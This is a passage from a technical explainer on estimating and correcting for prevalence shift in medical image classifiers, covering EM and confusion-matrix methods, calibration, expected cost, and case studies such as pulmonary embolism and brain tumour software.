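The third condition fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart or never predicts a rare one. If a class is never the most probable one but still gets higher probabilities on its own images than on other images, a team can average the probabilities instead of counting decisions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the result a soft confusion matrix, and the version based on counts a hard one. Lipton and colleagues also suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses. The team then can't estimate the merged classes' shares separately, but the estimates for the other classes can become usable.

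When the confusion matrix is close to having no inverse, small errors in the counts also become large errors in the estimated shares. Some shares may be negative, and Lipton and colleagues set these to zero when they reweight the training data. They recommend choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the highest minimum singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. A team can calculate this value before collecting any new images.

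### The expectation–maximisation procedure

Counting decisions treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 alike. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Their method is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data, here the labels, is missing. For two classes it works as follows:

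1. Run the classifier on all the new images, and take the training prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Correct each original probability to the current estimate by multiplying its odds by the odds of the current estimate divided by the odds of the training prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

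With more classes, step 2 multiplies each class's probability by its estimated share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier calibrated at 50% prevalence gives 18 of 100 new images a probability of 0.90 and the other 82 a probability of 0.10. The first iteration uses 50% as the current estimate, so the probabilities don't change. Their average is (18 × 0.90 + 82 × 0.10) / 100 = 24.4%.

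In the second iteration, the odds of the current estimate are 0.244 / 0.756 = 0.323. The odds of the 18 flagged images fall from 9 to 2.90, a probability of 0.744, and those of the other 82 fall from 0.111 to 0.036, a probability of 0.035. The new average is (18 × 0.744 + 82 × 0.035) / 100 = 16.2%. The estimate is 13.2% after the third iteration and 10.1% after the tenth, and it settles at 10%. At that value, the corrected probabilities are 0.50 and 0.012, and their average over the 100 images is again 10%, so further iterations leave the estimate unchanged.

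This matches the Rogan–Gladen estimate because the example has only two possible scores. With a full range of scores, EM uses more information, so its random error is usually smaller.

Each iteration raises the likelihood, which measures how well a given prevalence accounts for the new scores. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

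The likelihood can also be used to test whether prevalence has changed. If it has not, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for two classes. In simulations by Saerens and colleagues, the test was significant in all ten runs at every prevalence that differed from the training value by ten percentage points or more, and in none when prevalence was unchanged.

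### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM infers the classifier's error rates from its predicted probabilities, so an overconfident classifier gives a wrong estimate. If the logits in the worked example were twice as large, the scores would be 0.988 and 0.012 instead of 0.90 and 0.10. These scores would imply that the flags are almost free of errors, and EM would estimate a prevalence of 17%, close to the 18% of images flagged. Inverting the confusion matrix would still give 10%, because that method uses error rates measured on labelled images.

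Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the scores on a validation set before running EM. They recommend calibration with a constant for each class, such as the affine scaling described earlier.

Saerens and colleagues used the share of diseased cases in the training labels as the training prevalence in EM. Alexandari and colleagues instead use the average calibrated probability on the validation set, which can differ from that share if calibration is imperfect. Suppose 10% of validation images are diseased but the average probability is 12%, and the new images come from the same population. If EM starts from 10%, its estimate rises to 12% in the first iteration and then higher, although the prevalence has not changed. If it starts from 12%, it stays there and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 12% is still wrong as a prevalence, but its ratio to the starting value is 1, which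 correctly indicates no shift. In the experiments by Alexandari and colleagues, using the labels gave poor and sometimes harmful results when the calibration method had no constant terms.

### Accuracy on medical data

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on simulated data and three medical datasets, all of them tables of measurements rather than images. They trained every network on equal numbers of cases from each class.

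| Data | True prevalence | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Simulated | 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

Nearly all the estimates are too close to the training prevalence of 50%. EM was more accurate than the confusion-matrix method on every dataset except the liver data, but the comparison was probably biased against the confusion-matrix method. The team calculated the matrix on the training cases, where a network makes fewer errors than on new ones. This overstates sensitivity and specificity, which makes the correction too small. Later work measures the matrix on separate validation data.

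New datasets of 100 and 1,000 simulated cases gave about the same estimates when averaged over ten runs. Such averages mostly show bias and hide much of the random error in a single estimate. A hospital has only one sample, and with 100 images, the Rogan–Gladen estimate in the 10% example has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

Alexandari and colleagues resampled a set of retinal photographs from 73% healthy to 50% or 90%. They measured the error in each class's ratio of new share to old share. For the diseased grades, the true ratio is 1.85 at 50% healthy and 0.37 at 90%. The table gives the typical error with 1,500 validation images, calculated as the square root of the published median squared error. The confusion matrix is the soft version.

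| Method | Calibration | Error at 50% healthy | Error at 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| EM | Temperature only | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| EM | Temperature and constants | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Confusion matrix | None | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Confusion matrix | Temperature and constants | 0.68 | 0.12 |

EM with constants had the lowest error in both settings. When 90% of the images were healthy, EM without constants did worse than the confusion matrix, so the choice of calibration mattered more than the choice of method. The errors are still substantial. An error of 0.10 is more than a quarter of the true ratio of 0.37, although the average over five grades includes rare grades that are hard to estimate.

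*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* covers far more kinds of image and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Across 30 medical tasks, it found that data-driven methods can estimate prevalences "accurately and reliably". This is the broadest evidence in medical imaging that the approach works, but how well it applies to a new hospital depends on how the shifts arose. In the conference version, Godau and colleagues changed only the class shares, a condition under which estimation should work well. A new scanner or a different mix of patients would make estimation harder.

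In the conference version, Godau and colleagues also added small random errors to the true prevalences before recalibrating, and calibration remained good. Small estimation errors therefore seem tolerable, but they did not test the large errors that arise when the images have changed.

### When the error rates have changed

Suppose the specificity of the example classifier falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at a new hospital, perhaps because of a different scanner, and nobody notices. The true prevalence is 10%. The classifier flags 0.90 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 27% of images, and the team enters the old specificity into the formula:

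(0.27 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.80 = 21%

The estimate of 21% is more than twice the true prevalence of 10%, and more data would not correct it. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 22%, which is narrow but excludes the true value. EM would also converge to 21% if the scores were still 0.90 and 0.10. At a true prevalence of 1%, the same fall in specificity would give an estimate of 13%. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 matters much less when the disease is rare, and would change the estimate from 10% to about 9%.

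This could happen with the children's pneumonia images in the Kermany collection. At the Youden threshold, the classifiers flagged about 76% of the official test set. If their sensitivity and specificity on the validation split had both been 0.97, the formula would estimate a prevalence of 77%, compared with the true prevalence of 62.5%.

Some errors are easier to spot because they produce impossible estimates. In the earlier lung cancer example, the classifier would flag 8.7% of people in the screening programme. Correcting this figure with the specialist hospital's sensitivity (0.88) and specificity (0.80) gives a prevalence of −17%, which is too far below zero to be due to chance in a large sample. But a fall in specificity usually produces a plausible estimate, so a plausible estimate is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. A separate test for changes in the images should come first.

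### When the target has no such class

Prevalence estimates also assume that both datasets use the same classes. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* tested what happens when they do not. The classifier had learned six tumour subtypes from gene activity, including claudin-low, which made up 9.5% of its training patients. The two target cohorts, with 987 and 266 patients, used a standard with five subtypes that did not include claudin-low.

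Without this information, EM estimated claudin-low at 7.5% in the first cohort and 7.2% in the second, although the correct value under the targets' labels was zero. The classifier gave some patients a substantial probability of claudin-low, and EM could not distinguish them from real cases of a rare subtype. The estimates may be right in one sense, because the target cohorts probably include tumours that the training cohort's annotators would have called claudin-low but that were given other labels.

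The researchers also tried two procedures for detecting an absent class. One compared the total probability given to each class with the amount expected from the training data, and it had little power. The other fitted statistical models with different sets of classes and chose among them by a standard criterion. The chosen model left out at least one class in 27 of 30 simulated cohorts where every class was present.

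A simpler rule based on the EM estimates did better in simulations. Its average F1 for identifying absent classes was 0.995 when nothing else had changed, but fell to 0.543 when there was also a strong change in the patients' measurements and a change in prevalence. Classes that had become very rare rather than disappearing were also difficult, as were classes that annotators had merged into a neighbouring one.

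These data are not images, but the same problem can arise with images because EM uses only the classifier's probabilities. For instance, a hospital might grade an eye disease on a four-step scale when the classifier uses five steps. The study's remedy was to identify the absent class from the target's documentation and set its prevalence to zero before running EM. This raised accuracy in the larger cohort from 76.0% with unrestricted EM to 80.7%.

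### Registries, records and labelled samples

Prevalences from medical records and epidemiological studies do not depend on the classifier's error rates, but they may describe a different population or quantity. A disease registry typically covers everyone in a region, while a classifier is used only on people whom doctors have sent for imaging. Many registries count new cases per year, not the share of images that show disease. Hospital records are closer to the right population, but the prevalence they give depends on who supplied the diagnosis, as the chest X-ray labels showed. A prevalence taken from reports may be wrong for a classifier trained on image readings.

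Labelling a random sample of the new images avoids these problems if annotators follow the rules used for the original data. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for samples in which the share of positives equals the true prevalence.

| True prevalence | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40–60% | 45–55% | 48–52% |
| 10% | 5.5–17.4% | 7.4–13.3% | 8.6–11.6% |
| 1% | 0.2–5.4% | 0.4–2.5% | 0.6–1.6% |

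The number of labels needed depends on how the prevalence estimate will be used. For correcting probabilities, the error in log-odds matters most. With n labels and a prevalence of π, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1 / √(n × π × (1 − π)). An error of 0.5 in log-odds changes no probability by more than 0.12. Keeping the 95% margin within 0.5 takes about 60 labels at 50% prevalence, 170 at 10% and 1,550 at 1%. The last two samples would each include about 16 or 17 diseased patients. If patients have several images each, the team should sample patients and take one image from each.

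A team with many unlabelled images can reduce the labelling work by sampling flagged and unflagged images separately. It labels both samples and averages their disease rates, weighting each by its group's share of all images. In the 10% example, 400 labels divided equally between the two groups give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample. The estimate remains unbiased if specificity has changed, because the team uses the labels to measure how many flags are wrong.

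Labelling even 100 randomly chosen images would reveal the error in the example where specificity had fallen to 0.80. If ten of them showed disease, the interval for prevalence would be 5.5% to 17.4%, which excludes the formula's estimate of 21%.

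## Correcting predictions and test scores for a known prevalence

A team that knows the prevalence in its deployment population can correct the model's output probabilities for the new patients, recalculate its test scores for them, or do both. The classifier from the start was developed at 50% prevalence and used at 1%. If a hospital only recalculates the scores, it knows that 8.3% of flags will be correct, but its doctors still see "90%" beside each flagged image. Correcting only the probabilities shows the doctors 8.3%, but the hospital may have bought the product because of a published PPV of 90%.

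### Reweighting the outputs

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, use Bayes' rule to derive the output correction for any number of classes. Each class gets a weight, which is its share of the new population divided by its share of the old data:

corrected probability of class k = (p_k × w_k) / (sum of p_j × w_j over all classes j)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for class k and w_k is the weight. Dividing by the sum makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, this is the logit shift derived earlier. The following invented example has three classes, a model trained on equal numbers of each, and one image that the model considers probably cancer:

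| | Healthy skin | Benign lesion | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Share in the clinic | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Weight | 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Original probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability × weight | 0.24 | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| Corrected probability | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Healthy skin is now the most probable class, although a 19% chance of cancer is still almost four times the clinic's average.

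The old shares used in the correction must be the class shares that the network's outputs reflect. For a network trained on balanced batches, these are equal, whatever the class proportions in the dataset. A team could instead retrain the network on images sampled in the new proportions, but Sipka and colleagues point out that this would have to be repeated for every new population.

A single set of weights also assumes that prevalence changed in the same way for all patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) examines a case where it did not. A network had learned to use chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, and its AUROC was only 0.23 on a test set that reversed the association. Recalibrating the images with and without drains to a common prevalence raised the AUROC to 0.73. Applying one constant to all images could not have done this, because it leaves their order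 unchanged. A common prevalence suits a clinic where drains and pneumothorax are unrelated, but if the association persists, calibrated probabilities require each group's own deployment prevalence.

### A workflow in five steps

Godau and colleagues combine the correction with a choice of score and a decision rule:

1. Estimate the share of each class in the deployment population from medical records, epidemiological studies or the model's outputs. Check that the disease causes the appearance of the image.
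2. Fit affine scaling on labelled calibration data, weighting each class by its deployment prevalence divided by its prevalence in the calibration data.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, using the deployment prevalences.
4. For each image, make the decision with the lowest expected cost.
5. Check the result on data from the new site.

In step 2, suppose the calibration set has 500 diseased and 500 healthy images, and 10% of the hospital's patients are diseased. The weights are 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, so the diseased images count as 100 cases in the cross-entropy loss and the healthy ones as 900. If the model was already calibrated at 50% prevalence, the fit leaves the temperature at about 1 and sets the diseased class's constant about 2.20 below the healthy class's, which matches the reweighting formula. If the model was overconfident, the fit also corrects that, which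 the formula alone does not do.

The first four steps need no labelled images from the new hospital, but the fifth does. Godau and colleagues call the fifth step indispensable even though the other steps are based on theory.

### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average cost of a classifier's errors, with each class weighted by a stated prevalence. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, defines it as

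expected cost = sum of P_k × c_kj × R_kj over all true classes k and decisions j

P_k is the prevalence of class k, c_kj is the cost of decision j for a patient in class k, and R_kj is the share of class k that received decision j. R_kj comes from the test set, but a team can set P_k to the deployment prevalence. If every error costs 1 and correct decisions cost 0, expected cost is 1 minus accuracy at that prevalence.

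A normalised version divides the classifier's expected cost by that of the best fixed answer, such as flagging nobody. A value above 1 means that the fixed answer, which ignores the images, has the lower expected cost. The table applies both versions to the classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, first with both errors weighted equally and then with a missed patient weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

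| Cost of a miss | Prevalence | Expected cost | Best fixed answer | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 (either) | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 (flag nobody) | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.55 | 0.50 (flag everyone) | 5.1 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.149 | 0.50 (flag nobody) | 0.3 |

The last row is the sum of 0.01 × 50 × 0.10 for misses and 0.99 × 1 × 0.10 for false alarms. At 1% prevalence, the classifier's weighted error is ten times that of flagging nobody if all errors count equally, but 70% lower than that of flagging nobody if a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm.

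A normalised cost above 1 usually means the threshold is wrong for the stated costs and prevalence. With a calibrated probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1 for flagging a patient and p × 50 for not flagging, so flagging has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 1/51, or about 0.02. After correction to 1% prevalence, the example's two outputs are 0.083 and 0.001, so the hospital should flag the same images as before. With equal costs, the threshold would be 0.5 and the hospital should flag none.

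The possible decisions need not correspond one-to-one with the classes. Ferrer gives the example of a brain MRI, after which a doctor might operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Suppose sending home a patient with a tumour carries a penalty of 50, operating on a healthy patient carries a penalty of 20, and ordering tests carries a penalty of 1 for any patient. Sending the patient home then has the lowest expected penalty when the tumour probability is below 0.02, operating does when it is above 0.95, and ordering tests does in between. An uncorrected prevalence shift can put a patient's predicted probability on the wrong side of either threshold.

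Medical researchers often use a related score called net benefit. Ferrer shows that it equals the prevalence minus the expected cost, on a scale where a miss has a cost of 1. In the last row of the table, a false alarm has a cost of 1/50, the expected cost is 0.003 and the net benefit is 0.007. This is equivalent to finding seven patients per 1,000 screened without any false alarms. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always means that a classifier is no better than giving every patient the same answer. If two classifiers make errors with the same total cost, weighting misses and false alarms equally, F1 favours the one that flags more patients.

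The difficulty with expected cost is choosing the costs. Ferrer recommends setting them with experts in the task, who may disagree about whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Prevalence can also be uncertain, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes averaging the cost over a range of plausible class balances instead of relying on a single estimate. This requires the model to be calibrated across the whole range.

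### What the workflow gained

On the 24 two-class tasks tested by Godau and colleagues, the correction reduced expected cost by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Every error had a cost of 1, so the error rate fell by a quarter on average, for example from 12% to 9%. The baseline was easy to improve on because the networks were trained on balanced samples. Part of the gain may also come from correcting biases that existed before the shift.

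Reducing the number of errors does not necessarily improve care. When missed cases and false alarms are weighted equally, a corrected model flags fewer patients as the disease becomes rarer, so it can miss a larger share of the patients who have it. In the same experiments, choosing the more probable class after correction no longer gave the best balanced accuracy. A hospital more concerned about missed cases than false alarms needs to give missed cases more weight in step 4.

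Godau and colleagues also tested the effect of misjudged prevalences. They drew each class's assumed share from a normal distribution around the true value, raised anything below 1% to 1%, and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. Calibration stayed good, decisions stayed close to optimal, and expected cost on the development data still predicted expected cost at deployment.

This robustness may not extend to screening, where diseases are rarer than in these tests. Overestimating the prevalence by four percentage points makes the odds too high by a factor of 1.5 when the true prevalence is 10%, but by a factor of 5.2 when it is 1%.

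### Three ways to restate a test result

Suppose an enriched test set has 200 diseased and 800 healthy images. A classifier flags 180 of the diseased images and 40 of the healthy ones, so its PPV is 180/220 = 0.82. The team wants to know the PPV at a prevalence of 2%.

The PPV formula needs only the sensitivity of 0.90 and the false-positive rate of 0.05:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.27

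Weighting the test cases gives the same answer. Each diseased image counts as 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 images and each healthy one as 0.98/0.80 = 1.225:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 × 0.1 = 18 | 40 × 1.225 = 49 |
| Not flagged | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 760 × 1.225 = 931 |

The PPV is 18 / (18 + 49) = 0.27. F1, calculated from the same table, falls from 0.86 to 0.41. Weighting also works for scores that cannot be calculated from sensitivity and specificity, such as cross-entropy and the Brier score, because each is an average over all cases.

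The team could also resample the images, as the RARE25 organisers did in their bootstrap. Keeping all 800 healthy images and drawing 16 of the diseased ones at random gives a prevalence of 2%. Most draws contain between 12 and 16 flagged diseased images, so the PPV from a single draw is usually between about 0.23 and 0.29. Averaging the PPV over many draws brings it close to the formula's result but takes more computing.

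*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) explains why researchers need these corrections. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a test set that matched this prevalence would need about 10,000 labelled healthy cases for each diseased one.

The restated score can describe the model with either its original or its corrected outputs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* defines a prior-adjusted accuracy that weights the test cases and corrects the probabilities before applying the threshold. For the classifier developed at 50% prevalence and used at 1%, weighting alone gives an accuracy of 0.90. Correcting the probabilities as well gives 0.99, but only because the classifier then flags nobody. The paper's version of net benefit avoids this by also accounting for how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm.

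### Few cases remain few

None of these methods adds information about how well the classifier performs on each class. In the example, the team could duplicate healthy images until it had 9,800 of them alongside the 200 diseased ones. The PPV would again be 0.27, but it would appear to be based on 10,000 images and 670 flags. Treating those flags as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30. However, the flags include only 40 distinct false alarms, and accounting for the uncertainty in that number widens the interval to about 0.21 to 0.33.

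The iCAD breast-mass set is an extreme case, with only two benign masses among 449 cases. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90, the formula would give a PPV at 10% prevalence of 0.09, 0.17 or 1.00, depending on whether the classifier flagged both benign masses, one or neither. Weighting would count each benign mass as 202 cases, and resampling would repeat the same two masses.

Brabec and colleagues recommend planning a test set around the relative errors of sensitivity and the false-positive rate instead of a target prevalence. In the example with 1,000 images, the standard error is about 2% of the sensitivity but 15% of the false-positive rate. Adding healthy images would therefore improve the PPV estimate far more than adding diseased ones, even though the set already contains four times as many healthy images.

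### Known prevalence, partial success

The correction may not help even when the exact prevalence is known. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (Lu, Li and Evans, 2025) tested the correction on clinical measurements instead of images. The study used five datasets from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia, in which between 16% and 61% of patients had dengue. Its logistic regression models predicted dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count.

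The Thai data included measurements from two days, which gave 28 combinations of training and test data from different studies. Lu and colleagues restricted some of the test sets to the age range of the training patients, then corrected the probabilities using the true prevalence in the test data. The fit, measured by deviance (twice the total cross-entropy loss), improved in 20 of the 28 combinations. It did not improve in the other eight, even though the correction used the exact prevalence.

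The datasets probably differed in more than prevalence, because two results don't fit a change in prevalence alone. Before the age restriction, models trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.89, and the lowest came from a model trained on children and tested on patients aged up to 98. Thresholds carried over from the training data also often gave very unequal sensitivity and specificity.

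The correction would have been less reliable if the team had needed to estimate the prevalence. The confusion-matrix method gave several impossible values, and its median estimate was 28% too high, compared with 20% for expectation–maximisation. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities had a median error of only 2%, but this is weak support for the method because nearly every pair of datasets appeared in both directions. A bias towards the training prevalence would raise the estimate in one direction and lower it in the other, so the errors could cancel in the median. Lu and colleagues found none of the three methods consistently reliable.

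### Mistaking disease for a scanner effect

A correction designed for a different kind of shift can do harm. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for new scanners called unsupervised prediction alignment. It takes the model's scores on unlabelled images from the new scanner and replaces each with the score at the same percentile in a reference set from a familiar scanner. For example, if the 95th percentile is 0.70 on the new scanner and 0.50 on the familiar one, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.50.

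The team tested this on mammograms from three unfamiliar scanners. On one of them, a threshold chosen for the familiar scanner gave a Youden's index of only 0.295, which alignment raised to 0.651. On the other two, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for alignment. The method doesn't change how the images rank by score, so it can correct a threshold but cannot improve the AUROC.

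Alignment assumes that prevalence is roughly the same in both sets. This was reasonable in the mammography test, where cancer appeared in 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8% to 1.9% of the others. But suppose prevalence rises from 2% to 10% and the scanner stays the same. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 should now flag 18% of patients instead of 11.6%. Alignment would keep the share at 11.6%, in effect by raising the threshold. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, sensitivity would fall to about 0.79, and the hospital would miss about twice as many patients with the disease as it would without alignment.

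*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports this effect in networks that detect dividing cells in tissue. Dividing cells made up 32% to 45% of the cells from the original scanners. The researchers tested the networks on a new scanner at its natural prevalence, then resampled the cells to prevalences of 20% and 60%. The table gives F1 scores, which can be compared within each column because they share the same prevalence.

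| Network | Method | Natural prevalence | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original threshold | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-18 | Alignment | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Original threshold | 0.765 | 0.661 | 0.815 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Alignment | 0.781 | 0.597 | 0.783 |

Alignment helped at the natural prevalence but did worse than no correction at the other two. At a single threshold, it keeps the share of positive calls the same as on the original scanners. That share is too high when 20% of cells are dividing and too low when 60% are.

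When the new prevalence is known, the 2023 mammography paper proposes resampling the reference set to match it before aligning the scores. The prevalence should come from labels or records, because a new scanner also distorts estimates based on the model's outputs. If the cause of a shift is unclear, the paper advises against automatic recalibration and suggests waiting a few days so that staff can look for other causes.

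### Mistaking a scanner effect for disease

Prevalence correction can lead to the opposite mistake. In an earlier example, a new scanner reduced specificity from 0.90 to 0.80, and the prevalence estimate rose to 21% although the true prevalence was still 10%. If the model was calibrated at 10%, the hospital would add about 0.9 to every logit. Healthy images already scored too high on the new scanner, and the correction would raise their scores further. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this mistake can badly damage calibration.

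The study of dividing cells found the same problem when estimating prevalence. The new scanner changed the share of cells that the networks classified as positive, and the prevalence estimates exaggerated that change. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood cell images, found that a correction based on the confusion matrix lowered performance in all 18 combinations of target data and class shares, by an average of 0.035.

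In the blood-cell study, adjusting the image features worked better than adjusting the probabilities. Standardising the features with their average over all new images reduced performance when most of the cells were neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, probably because the average then largely reflected the mix of cells. Giving each predicted class equal weight in the average reduced that dependence and improved performance in all 18 combinations, by an average of 0.059.

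## From enriched test sets to routine patients

Developers often test diagnostic software on enriched sets, because a test at natural prevalence has to be very large. If 0.6% of screened women have breast cancer, a test with 100 cancers needs about 17,000 mammograms. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), six radiologists each read 100 mammograms in about three hours. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 500 hours to read 17,000, and a study that compares reading with and without software needs several radiologists to read everything twice. A set with the same 100 cancers and 300 healthy women would take each radiologist about 12 hours per reading. It would measure sensitivity just as precisely, to within about seven percentage points, and specificity to within three or four.

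The FDA accepts this reasoning. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities for radiologists, the agency acknowledges that a test under real clinical conditions may be impractical when very low prevalence would require too many patients.

How well the results carry over to routine patients depends on how the developers choose the test cases. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) enriched a public mammography collection by discarding healthy images at random until 119 of the remaining 390 images showed cancer. Random selection should keep the false-positive rate typical of the collection, whereas choosing healthy women with suspicious-looking lesions would raise it.

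An enriched test can show how often software detects the kinds of disease and flags the kinds of healthy patients in the set, and whether radiologists read those images better with its help. It cannot directly give the PPV in a clinic, and it cannot show how many cancers will be diagnosed after a negative screening result or how much work the software will save.

### Software for pulmonary embolism

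A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) examined an Aidoc product that flags suspected emboli on CT scans so that radiologists read those scans sooner. They used two years of scans from 17 facilities of one academic health system and used a language model to extract the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. The FDA's clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes Aidoc's own test on scans from six US sites.

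| | Manufacturer's test | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 499 | 30,678 |
| Prevalence | 42.9% | 10.7% |
| Sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Specificity | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| PPV reported | 73.7% | 92.3% |

The manufacturer reported a PPV of 73.7%, but the published rates correspond to 203 true positives and 17 false positives on its test set, a PPV of 92.3%. The reported value fits a prevalence of about 15%, so the company had apparently already adjusted it towards clinical prevalence.

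The PPV on the test set and the PPV in the hospitals are therefore the same, but only because two large differences cancel. They can be separated by changing one quantity at a time:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test | Manufacturer's test | Manufacturer's test | 92% |
| Hospitals | Manufacturer's test | Manufacturer's test | 66% |
| Hospitals | Manufacturer's test | Hospitals | 93% |
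| Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals | 92% |

The lower prevalence alone would have reduced the PPV by 27 percentage points, but the higher specificity made up for it. With the manufacturer's specificity, the hospitals would have had about 1,630 false alarms instead of about 240.

A pure prevalence shift would explain none of the change in sensitivity or specificity. The threshold is one possible cause. The clearance summary lists an alternative setting with a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 98.3%, and its confidence intervals include both hospital values. If the hospitals used that setting, that could explain nearly all of the difference, but this is conjecture until someone confirms which setting they used. A version change is a less likely cause, at least at the default setting. The FDA cleared the next version in July 2024, during the study period, and its sensitivity and specificity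 were both 94.4% on what appear to be the same 499 scans.

The mix of emboli probably also affects sensitivity. In the hospitals, the software found 99.3% of saddle emboli, which lie where the main lung artery divides, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches that the study distinguished. It found 89.7% of acute emboli and 65.3% of older ones, so leaving out all the older emboli would not raise the sensitivity to the manufacturer's 94.9%.

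Mansuri and colleagues say the comparison illustrates the gap between a controlled test and practice, but is not a direct one. They could not confirm that the hospitals ran the software version described in the clearance summary, and patients, scanning protocols and inclusion criteria also differed. Radiologists could see the software's flags when they wrote the reports that later served as the reference. This probably raised the measured sensitivity, because a flag could lead a radiologist to report an embolus they would otherwise have missed. The study also excluded 9,812 of the original 40,490 scans, mostly because of poor image quality, so its figures do not cover everything the software processed.

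Prevalence also affected comparisons between patient groups within the hospitals. Specificity was slightly lower for inpatients (98.8%) than for emergency patients (99.3%), but PPV was higher for inpatients (93.4% against 92.2%) because emboli were present in 16.4% of their scans and only 9.2% of emergency scans. At the emergency department's prevalence, the inpatients' PPV would have been about 88%.

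The company's second product looks for emboli on CT scans ordered for other reasons, where they are much rarer. In the manufacturer's test, which Innolitics also describes, 78 of 159 scans were positive, sensitivity was 89.7% and specificity was 90.1%. Mansuri and colleagues counted 457 confirmed emboli in 37,191 scans, a prevalence of 1.2%. At that prevalence, the manufacturer's figures predict a PPV of about 10%. The sensitivity of 73.5% and specificity of 99.8% measured on these scans give a PPV of about 80%. A team relying on the enriched test would have expected nine false alarms for every embolus found, but there was actually about one false alarm for every four emboli found.

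### A brain tumour test with 89% positives

Doctors often inject patients with a contrast agent containing gadolinium before an MRI scan, because many brain tumours then appear brighter, or "enhance". In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict, from scans taken without the agent, whether a tumour would enhance. A hospital might omit the injection when the network predicts no enhancement.

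Of the 1,109 test scans, 992 (89.4%) showed an enhancing tumour. The network had a sensitivity of 0.915 and a specificity of 0.744. Ruffle and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the predictive values at other prevalences. The last two columns show what would happen if doctors followed the network's prediction for 1,000 scans. The counts at 10% are calculated here from the same sensitivity and specificity.

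| Prevalence | PPV | NPV | Injections omitted | Enhancing tumours among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.4% (test set) | 0.968 | 0.510 | 155 | 76 |
| 50% | 0.781 | 0.898 | 414 | 42 |
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.953 | 546 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.988 | 678 | 9 |

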